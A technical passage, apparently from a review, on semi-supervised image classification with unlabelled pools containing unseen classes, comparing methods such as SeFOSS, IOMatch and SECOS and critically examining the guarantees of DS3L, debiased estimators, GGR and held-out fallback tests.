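$$\ell_s = -\frac{1}{\mu B}\sum_{i=1}^{\mu B}\frac{(Pv_i)\cdot z_i}{\lVert Pv_i\rVert\,\lVert z_i\rVert},$$

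and the update treats $z_i$ as fixed. No class weights appear in it, so a detector's mistake about a fox cannot affect this part of the training. The loss could become small in a useless way, by giving every image the same features, but the labelled loss works against that because it needs dogs and cats to differ.

Two further losses depend on the energy $E(x)$ of the weakly altered image. If the energy is low, the image gets a FixMatch pseudo-label. If it is high, the image adds

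$$\ell_e = \max\big(0,\ m-E(x)\big)^2,$$

which pushes its energy up to a margin $m$. With a margin of −5, a fox at −6 adds 1 to the sum, and the update lowers its logits. An odd-looking cat at −6 gets the same push, so this term carries the usual danger to hard seen-class examples. SeFOSS gives it a weight of only 0.0001, compared with 5 or 15 for the self-supervised loss. Both energy-based losses start after 50,000 of the 400,000 updates, once the features have settled.

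The next table shows results with CIFAR-10 as the seen classes and CIFAR-100 as the unseen ones, averaged over five sets of labels. It includes *Trash to Treasure*, a 2021 method that combines class detectors like OpenMatch's with a rotation task on all unlabelled images.

| Method | Accuracy, 100 labels per class | AUROC | Accuracy, 400 labels per class | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 54.51% | 0.62 | 75.57% | 0.74 |
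| FixMatch | 92.70% | 0.66 | 94.07% | 0.69 |
| *Trash to Treasure* | 86.99% | 0.57 | 86.11% | 0.57 |
| OpenMatch | 92.20% | 0.93 | 94.82% | 0.96 |
| SeFOSS | 91.49% | 0.90 | 93.73% | 0.92 |

SeFOSS gained 37 and 18 points over training on the labelled data alone but was slightly less accurate than FixMatch. It is better at recognising unseen classes, which matters for the second harm. Wallin and colleagues also conclude that specialised methods are mainly worth using when the classifier must detect unknown inputs. They suggest that earlier papers reported worse results for FixMatch because they changed its settings, for example by training it for fewer steps.

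The rotation task in *Trash to Treasure* turns an image by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270° and trains the network to identify the rotation. To do this for a picture of a fox, the network has to find the head and legs. The task makes less sense for pictures with no natural upright position, such as many microscope images. In this comparison, *Trash to Treasure* did worse than FixMatch on both measures, and its accuracy in one CIFAR-100 setting varied by 18 points between runs.

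An ablation of SeFOSS gives the clearest evidence that most of the performance comes from the feature loss. With 400 labels per class, that loss alone reached 93.87% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.90. Adding the pseudo-labels and the energy margin changed accuracy to 93.73% and AUROC to 0.92. A developer could leave out pseudo-labels and lose almost nothing, at least on this benchmark. On CIFAR-100, Wallin and colleagues report that lowering the energy threshold for pseudo-labels raised accuracy but worsened detection. They attribute this to more images getting pseudo-labels, although by their formula a lower threshold would give pseudo-labels to fewer images.

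SeFOSS was also stable enough to need no validation set for choosing a checkpoint. OpenMatch often collapsed when the seen classes came from CIFAR-100, and it needed 50 extra labels per class to find a good checkpoint, which reached 63.33%. SeFOSS reached 68.48% without those labels and 76.16% when it trained on them. These experiments used at least 25 labels per class, and the unseen classes in the test set also appeared in the unlabelled pool. They therefore don't show how SeFOSS handles very few labels or a class missing from the pool, such as an animal that the crawl never returned.

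A feature loss can use an unlabelled pool even if it contains none of the seen classes. Roy and Etemad (2024), in *Scaling Up Semi-supervised Learning with Unconstrained Unlabelled Data*, applied contrastive and rotation losses to unlabelled images from 100 ImageNet classes while classifying four other image sets. They report an average gain of 4.79 points over earlier semi-supervised methods, and another 5.61 points from a pool ten times as large. Their method also applies strong alterations and blending to the labelled images, so the first gain doesn't all come from the pool. The second gain is better evidence that the unlabelled images helped.

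### One output for everything unknown

Feature losses don't give the classifier a correct label for an image from an unseen class, such as a fox. Adding an "unknown" output does, so the network can train on the fox image with a true label. One such output might be enough for many unseen classes, because *Rethinking Safe Semi-supervised Learning* found that, in several methods, images from different unseen classes clustered in the same part of the feature space. Maps of the image regions the network used suggest that this happened because it relied on the animal's body for a seen class, but for unseen classes it relied on colours, edges and corners, which many classes share.

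The paper's own method builds the extra class in four steps.

1. A network trains on the labelled images and on the rotation task.
2. The average features of each seen class become its prototype, and Otsu's method sets a cut-off on the distance to the nearest prototype.
3. The images beyond the cut-off supply one more prototype, for "unknown".
4. Training continues with pseudo-labels and consistency regularisation over $K+1$ classes, as if every image now had a valid label.

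The features of trucks are probably more likely than those of foxes to gather with the other unknowns. A fox has the kind of ears and fur that the network uses to recognise dogs, so its features may lie among those of dogs instead.

IOMatch (2023) avoids an early decision about which images are unknown. According to Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse Teacher-Students for Deep Safe Semi-Supervised Learning under Class Mismatch*, it combines an ordinary classifier over the $K$ seen classes, a yes-or-no detector for each class, and a classifier over $K+1$ classes. A simple way to form a joint target from the first two is to multiply each class probability $p_k$ by its detector's answer $o_k$ and give the remainder to "unknown":

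$$\tilde{q}_k = p_k\,o_k \quad (k\le K), \qquad \tilde{q}_{K+1} = 1-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\,o_k.$$

The fox from the CaliMatch example had class probabilities of (0.9, 0.08, 0.02) and detector outputs of (0.3, 0.1, 0.05). Its joint target is about 0.27 for "dog", 0.01 for "cat", almost nothing for "horse" and 0.72 for "unknown". The $K+1$ classifier then trains on this target with cross-entropy, and training can use every unlabelled image.

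In the 2026 comparison by Chen, Shao and colleagues, with five labels per class on CIFAR-10, IOMatch was 63 points more accurate than a model trained only on the labelled data and 6 points more accurate than FixMatch. IOMatch's extra "unknown" output may have been more useful for training than as an answer, since its open-set balanced accuracy was below that of an equally accurate classifier that never answers "unknown".

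The danger of an extra class shows in its gradient. Suppose an odd-looking cat has probabilities of 0.2 for dog, 0.5 for cat, 0.1 for horse and 0.2 for "unknown", and the method labels it "unknown". The gradient on the logits is

$$(0.2,\ 0.5,\ 0.1,\ 0.2)-(0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 1) = (0.2,\ 0.5,\ 0.1,\ -0.8),$$

so the update lowers the cat logit more than any other wrong answer would be lowered. The closer the network was to the truth, the harder the wrong label pushes it away. SCOMatch (2024) tries to reduce such errors by putting only reliable unknown examples into the extra class, as Yuan and colleagues describe it. A strict selection protects the odd-looking cat, but it also teaches the network about the trucks and leaves out the foxes.

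Wang and colleagues give every unlabelled image a weight as a member of "unknown" instead:

$$s = \gamma\,\big(1-\max_k p_k\big) + (1-\gamma)\,p'_{K+1},$$

where $p'_{K+1}$ is the probability of "unknown" from the $K+1$ classifier and $\gamma$ balances the two parts. Take $\gamma = 0.5$. A cat with 0.5 for its best class and 0.5 for "unknown" gets a weight of 0.5. A fox with 0.95 for "dog" and 0.6 for "unknown" gets about 0.33, so the cat counts as more unknown than the fox. To contain such mistakes, Wang and colleagues use separate networks for classifying seen classes and detecting unseen ones. The cat's weight then affects the detector, and the classifier keeps its features.

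### When some seen classes are rare in the pool

A web crawl can return 30,000 images of dogs and 300 of horses. The network then trains on few horse images, so its predictions for them stay uncertain and it may treat them as unknown. In October 2026, Yuan and colleagues tested several methods on unlabelled pools that were imbalanced and contained unseen classes. The labelled sets had ten images per class, and the table gives accuracy on the seen classes. FreeMatch, the FixMatch variant with adaptive thresholds, has no mechanism for unseen classes.

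| Seen classes | FreeMatch | IOMatch | SCOMatch | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.45% | 67.33% | 63.41% | 71.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | 32.56% | 38.90% | 30.57% | 42.65% |
| SVHN | 89.10% | 87.98% | 88.52% | 90.38% |
| Food-101 | 19.64% | 7.62% | 13.14% | 19.82% |
| ImageNet-100 | 27.39% | 9.04% | 17.36% | 27.52% |

On Food-101, a set of photographs of 101 dishes, and on ImageNet-100, the methods with an "unknown" class did far worse than FreeMatch. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the assumption that the pool is balanced. Their explanation is consistent with the danger to rare classes, though they did not count how many seen-class images were classified as "unknown".

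Their own method puts unknown images in the middle of the feature space. It spreads the average features $\mu_c$ of the seen classes evenly around a central point, the hub $\bar{\mu} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_c \mu_c$. In every batch, it takes the tenth of the images with the highest uncertainty, a set $U$, and pulls their features towards the hub:

$$L_{\text{oc}} = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{i\in U}\lVert z_i-\bar{\mu}\rVert^2.$$

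An image at the hub is about equally far from every seen class, so the classifier assigns little evidence to any of them. A theorem in the paper bounds the evidence near the hub, but it does not show that the images sent there belong to unseen classes. The rule always selects a tenth of the unlabelled images in a batch, so some selections must be wrong when the mismatch ratio is low. In a batch of 448 unlabelled images, it selects about 45. At a mismatch ratio of 5%, only about 22 images in the batch belong to unseen classes, so at least half of the selected images belong to seen classes.

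The method scored highest in every comparison, but its lead over FreeMatch on Food-101 and ImageNet-100 was less than 0.2 points, which is within the spread between runs. On CIFAR-100 it was 3.25 points above FixMatch. In an ablation on CIFAR-10 with four labels per class, most of the improvement came from drawing together the images of each seen class, which added 10.5 points, while the handling of unknown images added 2.6. The paper uses supervised training only as an upper bound, so the results don't show whether any of these methods beat training on the labelled images alone.

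### Grouping the unseen examples into new classes

Open-world methods, such as ORCA and NACH (both 2022), sort the unseen-class images into separate new categories. Foxes and trucks then have different training targets instead of sharing one, which could help the network learn more detailed features. In the 2025 study by He and colleagues, ORCA's accuracy on seen classes rose with the number of unseen-class images.

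The new categories have no names. A network may put foxes in output 7 and trucks in output 8, but the developer can't tell from the output numbers which is which. Researchers usually score such a network by *Hungarian matching*, which finds the pairing of outputs with true classes that gives the highest accuracy. This requires true labels for the unseen classes, which the developer lacks.

Liu, Yang and colleagues make this criticism in *SECOS* (2026) and replace the anonymous categories with words. Their method starts with a list of names for all the seen and unseen classes and uses CLIP, a model that learned from captioned pictures to match images with text.

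1. A large CLIP model, the teacher, compares every unlabelled image with descriptions of every listed class and assigns the closest name.
2. For each unseen class, the most confident half of the images with that name become training examples.
3. In each batch, the method also looks for clear cases among all the classes. It keeps an image if exactly one name is both among the image's own most probable names and a name for which the image scores in the top 5% of the batch.
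4. A smaller CLIP model trains on these images and the labelled ones. With $V_x$ for the image's features, $E_c$ for the text features of class $c$ and $a$ for a scale factor, the loss is the cross-entropy
$$\ell(x,y) = -\log\frac{\exp(a\,V_x\cdot E_y)}{\sum_c \exp(a\,V_x\cdot E_c)}.$$

Most of the smaller model stays frozen, and training changes only small added layers and a final projection.

On CIFAR-100, Liu and colleagues used 50 seen classes with 250 labels each and 50 unseen classes, which gives a mismatch ratio of 67%. The next table compares SECOS with the same model trained only on the labelled data. CUB contains photographs of 200 bird species.

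| Training | CIFAR-100, seen | CIFAR-100, unseen | CUB, seen | CUB, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 90.0% | 14.4% | 79.5% | 22.6% |
| SECOS | 87.1% | 82.6% | 82.0% | 75.1% |

The gain on unseen classes is very large, but on CIFAR-100 accuracy on the seen classes fell by 2.9 points. This drop may not reflect worse features, because both models could choose from all 100 class names, and a model that rarely picks an unseen name will rarely mistake a seen class for an unseen one. Closed-set accuracy, with the choice limited to the 50 seen names, would show whether the features are worse.

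The paper does not compare SECOS with FixMatch, so its gain over that method is unknown. It also does not report results for the large teacher used directly as a classifier, a baseline that would show how much of the 82.6% comes from training on the pool and how much from CLIP's pretraining.

SECOS assumes that every image in the pool belongs to one of the listed classes. If the list has "fox" but not "raccoon", the teacher must give a raccoon one of the listed names, so the image is still mislabelled. A developer can extend the list after looking through the 3,000 hand-sorted photographs, but a web crawl will always contain something nobody thought to list.

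### Starting from a large pretrained model

A pretrained network raises the baseline that training with the unlabelled pool has to beat, as Oliver and colleagues found in 2018. Using one may also matter more than the choice of semi-supervised method. Park and colleagues repeated their nine ImageNet tasks with a vision transformer, a different type of network, pretrained with the self-supervised method DINO. FixMatch's average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 72.8%, and adding OpenCoS raised it to 75.5%. Learning from the unseen classes therefore still helped, but much less than changing the network. Park and colleagues did not report the transformer's accuracy with labels alone, so it is unclear whether the unlabelled pool still improved on that.

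The best pretrained model to start from depends on the task. Liu and colleagues list results for SimGCD, an open-world method, starting from two pretrained models. The accuracies on unseen classes rely on Hungarian matching.

| Dataset | Seen, DINO | Seen, CLIP | Unseen, DINO | Unseen, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 81.2% | 82.6% | 77.8% | 79.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 65.6% | 76.8% | 57.7% | 54.6% |
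| Stanford Cars | 71.9% | 81.4% | 45.0% | 73.1% |
| Oxford Flowers | 80.9% | 87.8% | 66.5% | 69.0% |
| Oxford Pets | 85.9% | 75.2% | 88.6% | 95.7% |

CLIP was 28 points better on unseen cars, perhaps because captions on the web often include the model of a car. It lost almost 11 points on the seen breeds of cats and dogs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their approach depends on what the image-text training covered. A rare lesion that appears in few captions would be harder for it than a fox.

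Pretraining also means that a class with no labels may not be new to the model. The developer's labelled set has no foxes, but CLIP's pretraining data almost certainly included captioned images of them. That should make foxes easier to separate from dogs, provided that further training preserves what CLIP learned. The labels-alone row for SECOS suggests that further training may not preserve it. The model was given the names of all 100 CIFAR-100 classes but classified only 14.4% of the unseen-class images correctly, which Liu and colleagues attribute to a strong bias towards the labelled classes. Adapting an image-text model to six animals could therefore make it more likely to classify a fox as a dog, even if the data used to adapt it contains no foxes.

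Few studies have directly tested pretrained models on pools with unseen classes, and the results above do not separate the harm those classes do from the benefit of the rest of the pool. A developer who starts from a pretrained model should run the three-arm test with it and add a baseline that trains only the last layer on the labels and keeps the rest of the network frozen. This baseline takes little computation, and in Park and colleagues' SVHN experiment it was almost 15 points better than retraining the whole network on the same labels.

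## What a promise of "no worse than labelled data alone" can mean

Several of the methods above come with a promise that adding unlabelled data will not make a classifier worse than one trained on the labelled data alone, but these promises differ in what they compare.

| Promise | What it compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lower training loss | Loss on the labelled examples used in training | DS3L's Theorem 3 |
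| Lower expected error | Average error on new examples | Debiased estimators |
| No harm in one update | Labelled loss before and after a single step | GGR |
| No harm found on held-out data | Accuracy on labelled examples kept out of training | A test with a fallback |

A developer mainly cares about the error on new examples, and the other promises matter only as far as they affect it. A network that has memorised its 180 labelled photographs has almost zero training loss, even if it gets 40% of new photographs wrong.

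### Earlier theory

Cozman, Cohen and Cirelo (2003), in *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models*, linked the harm from unlabelled data to wrong model assumptions in classifiers that describe each class by a probability distribution. Suppose a developer models dogs and cats with one bell curve each, using a single feature whose value is near 0 for dogs and near 1 for cats. A few labelled examples put the boundary near 0.5. The developer then adds thousands of unlabelled examples, a third of which are foxes with values near 6. The best fit now uses one curve for dogs and cats together and the other for foxes, so the classifier assigns almost every dog and cat to the same class. The unlabelled data made the classifier worse because the model had no curve for foxes.

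Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008), in *Unlabeled Data: Now It Helps, Now It Doesn't*, asked when an unlabelled pool helps, given that the assumptions are right. They considered classes that form clusters with gaps between them. The pool helps when it has enough examples to reveal a gap that the labelled examples are too sparse to show. It doesn't help if the gap is wide enough for the labelled examples to show it, or so narrow that even the pool is too sparse.

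Li and Zhou (2015), in *Towards Making Unlabeled Data Never Hurt*, designed a method for the worst case. It uses support vector machines, which separate two classes with as wide a margin as possible. The method finds several boundaries that pass through sparse regions of the data, each of which gives a candidate labelling $\hat{y}_t$ of the pool. In its simplest form, it then chooses the labelling $y$ that solves

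$$\max_y\ \min_t\ \Big[\text{agree}(y,\hat{y}_t)-\text{agree}(y_{\text{svm}},\hat{y}_t)\Big],$$

where "agree" is the share of the pool on which two labellings match, and $y_{\text{svm}}$ is the labelling from the labelled-only baseline. Choosing $y = y_{\text{svm}}$ makes every difference zero, so the best worst case is never negative. If one of the candidates is the true labelling, the chosen labelling is therefore at least as accurate as the baseline.

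This argument fails when the unlabelled data contains foxes, because no candidate can label them correctly. Even if one candidate labels every dog and cat correctly, the chosen labelling could agree with it on five more foxes and five fewer cats than the baseline does. The total agreement would be the same, but the accuracy on cats would be lower. Guo and colleagues point out that earlier safe methods typically assumed that labelled and unlabelled data came from the same distribution, and used shallow models such as support vector machines. Li and Liang (2019), in *Safe semi-supervised learning*, also list the choice of performance measure as a safety issue, because a method can be safe by one measure and harmful by another.

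Without any assumptions, many methods cannot guarantee that they will do no worse than labelled data alone. *Improved Generalization in Semi-Supervised Learning* (Mey and Loog, 2022) describes a proof that, for a broad family of classifiers and under mild conditions, there is always some labelling of the pool for which the semi-supervised classifier does worse on the pool than the supervised one. For example, if the pool changes the answer for one photograph from "dog" to "cat", the photograph might really show a dog. A promise about expected error therefore needs an assumption about the data, and Mey and Loog note that it is unclear whether developers can check the usual ones.

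### DS3L's safety theorem

DS3L learns a weight for each unlabelled example. In their abstract, Guo and colleagues claim that its result is "never worse than learning from merely labeled data". Their conclusion adds that this is in terms of the empirical risk, which is the average loss on the labelled training examples:

$$\hat{R}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(h(x_i;\theta),y_i\big).$$

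Here $h(x_i;\theta)$ is the network's prediction for example $x_i$ and $\ell$ is the loss. Theorem 3 compares DS3L's network $\hat{\theta}$ with a supervised network $\theta_{\text{SL}}$, and the claim is that $\hat{R}(\hat{\theta})\le\hat{R}(\theta_{\text{SL}})$. But Guo and colleagues define $\theta_{\text{SL}}$ as the network that minimises this same loss, so no network of the same kind can have a lower one:

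$$\hat{R}(\theta_{\text{SL}})\le\hat{R}(\theta)\quad\text{for every }\theta.$$

Taken together, the two inequalities leave only $\hat{R}(\hat{\theta})=\hat{R}(\theta_{\text{SL}})$. At best, DS3L equals the baseline on the labelled training examples.

DS3L can achieve this equality if its weighting function can give every unlabelled example a weight of zero, because the inner problem is then the same as training on the labels alone. However, the equality also means that ignoring the pool is already an optimal solution to the outer problem. Other weightings can at best match its labelled loss, and that loss doesn't show which of the tied weightings will work well on new data. Two weightings might both produce networks that fit all 180 labelled photographs, and so be equally safe by the standard of Theorem 3, even though one network has 90% accuracy on new photographs and the other has 50%.

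In practice, DS3L only approximates the solution, and a baseline may stop training before it reaches the minimum. DS3L could then have a lower training loss than that baseline, but the theorem doesn't cover this case, and a lower training loss wouldn't imply a lower test error.

### DS3L's bound on expected loss

Theorem 4 concerns the expected loss on new examples, $R(\theta)$, which is closer to what a developer needs. In the published paper, Guo and colleagues define $\alpha^*$ as the parameters of the weighting function that maximise $R(\hat{\theta}(\alpha))$, and $\hat{\alpha}$ as those in a set of candidates that maximise $\hat{R}(\hat{\theta}(\alpha))$. They then state that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

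$$R\big(\hat{\theta}(\alpha^*)\big)\le R\big(\hat{\theta}(\hat{\alpha})\big)+\frac{3\kappa+\sqrt{4d\ln n+8\ln(2/\delta)}}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of parameters in the weighting function, $n$ is the number of labelled examples, and $\kappa$ limits how quickly the loss can change with $\alpha$.

The signs must be wrong, since maximising a loss would select the worst weights. The paper's own training objective minimises it. The theorem builds on work by Zhao, Milani Fard and colleagues (2018), in *Metric-Optimized Example Weights*, who maximise a performance measure for which higher values are better. Guo and colleagues seem to have replaced that measure with a loss without reversing the signs. Changing only the maximisation to a minimisation would make the inequality trivial, because $\alpha^*$ would have the lowest expected loss by definition. The two sides must also change places:

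$$R\big(\hat{\theta}(\hat{\alpha})\big)\le R\big(\hat{\theta}(\alpha^*)\big)+\frac{3\kappa+\sqrt{4d\ln n+8\ln(2/\delta)}}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The corrected bound compares the learned weighting with the best weighting in its family, not with the labelled-only baseline. If the family includes a weight of zero for every unlabelled example, the best weighting is at least as good as the baseline, so the learned one is worse than the baseline by at most the bound's last term.

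That term is large for realistic numbers of labels. With $d=100$, the 2,400 labels of the CIFAR-10 experiments and $\delta=0.05$, it is at least 1.14, even if $\kappa$ is zero. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound would allow any error rate. Reducing the term to 0.02 would take about 17 million labels. Guo and colleagues argue that DS3L converges faster than supervised training because $d$ is far smaller than the number of parameters in the network. But it converges towards the best weighting in its family, which may still produce a poor classifier.

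The proof may have another gap. Zhao, Milani Fard and colleagues choose the weights on a separate validation set, so the score fairly estimates each trained model's performance. DS3L has no separate validation set, so their argument does not carry over directly. A network that has memorised its labelled examples has a low $\hat{R}$ even if its expected loss is high.

### Removing the bias from the unlabelled loss

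*Don't fear the unlabelled* takes a different approach to expected error. An ordinary semi-supervised objective adds an unlabelled loss $H$ to the labelled loss $L$, so its average is no longer the expected loss that the developer wants to minimise. The *Don't fear the unlabelled* estimator computes $H$ on the labelled examples too and subtracts it:

$$\hat{R}_{\text{De}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n_l}\sum_{i\in D_l}L(\theta;x_i,y_i)+\frac{\lambda}{n_u}\sum_{i\in D_u}H(\theta;x_i)-\frac{\lambda}{n_l}\sum_{i\in D_l}H(\theta;x_i),$$

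where $n_l$ and $n_u$ are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled examples. If a developer picks photographs at random from one collection to label, $H$ has the same average on both sets. The last two terms then cancel on average, whatever the value of $\lambda$, and only the expected loss remains. Statisticians call this assumption *missing completely at random*.

The benefit is a more precise estimate. For a fixed network and the best choice of $\lambda$, the variance of the estimate is

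$$\left(1-\frac{n_u}{n_l+n_u}\,\rho^2\right)\times\text{the variance with labels alone},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between $L$ and $H$. With 99% of the examples unlabelled, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by about 25%, and a correlation of 0.1 reduces it by only 1%.

The method did well in experiments where this assumption held. On DermaMNIST, a set of skin images with classes of very unequal size, ordinary pseudo-labelling with 1,000 labels lowered the average accuracy per class from 26.9% to 22.0%, while the debiased version raised it to 28.8%. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, debiasing raised the accuracy of a modified FixMatch from 93.87% to 95.44%, about the same as the original FixMatch's 95.48%.

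A pool with unseen classes breaks the assumption, because a photograph of a fox has no chance of being in the labelled set. Let $p$ be the mismatch ratio, and let $h_S(\theta)$ and $h_U(\theta)$ be the average unlabelled loss on seen and unseen classes. Suppose the labelled examples still represent the pool's seen-class examples fairly. The average over the pool is then $(1-p)h_S+p\,h_U$, and the average over the labelled set is $h_S$. The expected value of the objective becomes

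$$R(\theta)+\lambda\big[(1-p)h_S(\theta)+p\,h_U(\theta)-h_S(\theta)\big]=R(\theta)+\lambda p\,\big[h_U(\theta)-h_S(\theta)\big].$$

The remaining bias is the product of the loss weight, the mismatch ratio, and the difference in average unlabelled loss between unseen and seen classes. Unlike a constant bias, which would do no harm, this one changes with $\theta$, so training can reduce it in ways that increase $R(\theta)$.

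For example, let $H$ be the entropy of the prediction, with $\lambda=1$ and $p=0.4$. Classifier A has an average entropy of 0.3 on the six animals and 0.9 on foxes, so the foxes raise its objective by 0.24. Classifier B has the same entropy on the six animals but only 0.1 on foxes, so the foxes lower its objective by 0.08. B is overconfident about foxes, but its objective would be lower than A's even if its expected loss on the six animals were 0.3 higher.

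The ordinary objective also includes the term $\lambda p\,h_U$, so debiasing doesn't reduce the pressure to make confident predictions on foxes. A filter can help by lowering $p$ among the accepted examples. But if it also rejects hard seen-class examples, the accepted ones no longer match the labelled set, which creates a new bias.

### When a better estimate needs more labels

Even when the labelled and unlabelled data share the same classes, a guarantee can fail if there are few labels. *A Unified Framework for Semiparametrically Efficient Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025) introduces a "safe estimator" that is always at least as efficient as the supervised one it starts from. But efficiency usually describes an estimate's variance as the number of labels grows without limit, and developers use unlabelled data because they have few labels.

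Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculate what happens with a limited number of labels. They study a method called PPI++, which estimates an average from a few true labels and many pseudo-labels. Its estimator has the same form as the debiased objective, and it learns the weight $\lambda$ from the labelled examples. Earlier work had shown that PPI++ is never worse than using the labels alone when labels are plentiful. Mani and colleagues show that errors in the learned weight can cancel the benefit. For normally distributed data and an unlimited pool, PPI++ improves on the labels alone only if the correlation between true labels and pseudo-labels exceeds

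$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-2}}.$$

The threshold falls from 0.21 with 24 labels to 0.07 with 180, a level that useful pseudo-labels should easily exceed. The result concerns estimating an average, but Mani and colleagues argue that the same problem affects fitting a model, because the theory there relies on a similar reduction in variance. *Don't fear the unlabelled* gives some practical support for this, since attempts to estimate the best $\lambda$ from a few labels gave unsatisfactory results.

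### What GGR guarantees in one update

GGR, which removes the part of the unlabelled gradient that opposes the labelled one, comes with a guarantee about a single step. Let $g_s$ be the labelled gradient and $v=g_s+\lambda_u\tilde{g}_u$ the total gradient after the correction. Since $g_s\cdot\tilde{g}_u$ is never negative, $g_s\cdot v$ is at least $\lVert g_s\rVert^2$. If a constant $C$ limits how quickly the gradient of the labelled loss can change, a step of size $\eta$ gives

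$$L_{\text{sup}}(\theta-\eta v)\le L_{\text{sup}}(\theta)-\eta\,(g_s\cdot v)+\frac{C\eta^2}{2}\lVert v\rVert^2.$$

If the step size $\eta$ is at most $\dfrac{g_s\cdot v}{C\lVert v\rVert^2}$, the last term cancels at most half of the middle term, so the labelled loss falls by at least $\frac{\eta}{2}(g_s\cdot v)$.

In the earlier two-parameter example, the labelled gradient was (1, 0) and GGR's total gradient was (1, 1). With $C=1$, the guarantee holds for step sizes up to 0.5, and a step of 0.1 lowers the labelled loss by at least 0.05. But if the labelled gradient shrinks to (0.01, 0) late in training while the corrected unlabelled gradient stays at (0, 1), the guarantee holds only for step sizes up to about 0.0001, which is a hundred times smaller than a learning rate of 0.01.

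Guo and colleagues similarly claim in their Theorem 1 that DS3L never raises the labelled loss from one step to the next. Their stated conditions do not seem sufficient. Suppose a network has one parameter, the labelled gradient is 1, and an unlabelled example with a weight of 0.5 has a gradient of −3. The total gradient is −0.5, so even a small step raises the labelled loss. GGR would remove the unlabelled part and leave a total of 1.

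Chen, Shao and colleagues describe GGR's guarantee as local and first-order. It covers only the current batch, so a step that lowers the loss on 64 labelled images may raise it on the rest. It also holds only if the uncorrected parameters stay fixed, but by default GGR leaves the output layers uncorrected and lets them change. Optimisers such as Adam rescale each parameter's update, which can turn a harmless direction into one that raises the labelled loss.

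They also compare GGR with discarding the pool in a simplified model, where the unlabelled gradient is $\beta$ times the true labelled gradient plus noise at right angles to it. If $\beta$ is equally likely to be 0.5 or −0.9 and $\lambda_u=1$, the average progress is 1 when a method discards the unlabelled gradient, 0.8 when it uses all of it, and 1.25 with GGR. This calculation assumes that GGR uses the exact gradient over all possible labelled examples, but a developer has only a noisy estimate.

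The guarantee doesn't compare the finished classifier with the baseline either. Training may lower the labelled loss at every step for both, yet produce networks with very different errors on new photographs.

### A held-out test with a fallback

The developer can instead train both classifiers, test them on labelled photographs held out from training, and use the baseline unless the semi-supervised classifier does better. As He and colleagues note, safe methods generally assume that unseen classes do harm. This fallback rule does not rely on that assumption, and the three-arm test described earlier already produces the two classifiers it compares. However, the held-out photographs must resemble those the classifier will receive in use.

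The main weakness is sampling error. If a classifier's true accuracy is 80%, its measured accuracy on 100 photographs has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{100}}=0.04,$$

or 4 percentage points. A loss of 2 points could easily go unnoticed. *Don't fear the unlabelled* cites the scarcity of labels as a reason to want theoretical guarantees, but with few labels it is also hard to check the assumptions behind those guarantees.

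Testing both classifiers on the same photographs helps, because photographs that both get right or both get wrong do not affect the difference. Let $b$ be the share that only the semi-supervised classifier gets right and $c$ the share that only the baseline gets right. The difference in accuracy is $b-c$, and its standard error on $n$ photographs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose the baseline is right on 80 of 100 photographs and the semi-supervised classifier on 78. Only the semi-supervised classifier is right on 3 of them ($b=3\%$), and only the baseline is right on 5 ($c=5\%$). The standard error of the difference in accuracy is 2.8 points, compared with 5.8 if each classifier were tested on its own 100 photographs. Using the same photographs helps most when the classifiers make many of the same mistakes, which is likely when they share a network design and labelled set.

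Even a paired test on 100 photographs can miss a loss of 2 points. If these percentages were the true rates, the worse classifier would score higher in nearly one test in five. A standard error of 1 point would require about 800 photographs with pairing, or about 3,300 for each classifier without pairing. The developer could take the 800 from the 1,800 seen-class photographs in the hand-sorted sample, but would have to label the animal in each of the 800 and remove them from the pool before training.

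Under a stricter rule, the developer adopts the semi-supervised classifier only if its lead exceeds 1.64 standard errors. If the two classifiers were equally accurate, the developer would still adopt the semi-supervised one in about one test in twenty. With 100 photographs and the disagreement above, the lead would have to exceed 4.6 points, so the developer would often reject a real gain of 2 points but rarely a gain of 15. With 800 photographs, the required lead would be about 1.6 points.

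The developer should choose the method and its settings on other labelled data and use the held-out photographs only once. If the developer tries 20 settings that are all exactly as good as the baseline, and their sampling errors are independent, the best one will score about 5 points above the baseline on average on the same 100 photographs. The test applies to the particular network that the developer will use, so retraining it with a new seed requires a new test.

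Like the three-arm test, the fallback rule covers only the first harm unless the held-out set also includes photographs of unseen classes.

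## Choosing how much to use and which errors to avoid

A developer who uses the unlabelled pool must set two thresholds. The first determines which unlabelled photographs the network learns from during training. The second determines which photographs the trained network classifies and which it rejects. Adjusting either threshold reduces one kind of error but increases another, and the usual measures may not show the increase.

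### A strict or a loose training threshold

We can compare two thresholds on the membership score using a hypothetical pool of 10,000 photographs, 4,000 from seen classes and 6,000 from unseen ones. *Purity* is the share of accepted photographs that belong to seen classes.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold | Extra photographs under the loose one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen-class photographs | 2,000 | 3,600 | 1,600 |
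| Unseen-class photographs | 300 | 1,800 | 1,500 |
| Purity | 87% | 67% | 52% |
| Share of all seen-class photographs | 50% | 90% | 40% |

The strict threshold gives higher purity, but the choice depends on how much the extra 3,100 photographs help or harm the classifier, which purity doesn't measure. If each of the 1,600 extra seen-class photographs helps by an average amount $v$ and each of the 1,500 extra unseen-class ones harms by an average amount $c$, the loose threshold is better when $1{,}600\,v > 1{,}500\,c$, which means $c$ is less than about $1.07\,v$.

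The strict threshold discards half of the seen-class photographs, and these 2,000 tend to be the hard ones. The network has the most to learn from them, so $v$ may be large, but they also get more wrong pseudo-labels. If 30% of the extra 1,600 are labelled wrongly, the loose threshold adds 1,120 correct pseudo-labels and 1,980 wrong ones. A cat with the pseudo-label "dog" counts as a success under purity, because cat is a seen class, although Chen, Shao and colleagues found that such photographs can oppose the labelled examples more directly than unseen-class ones do.

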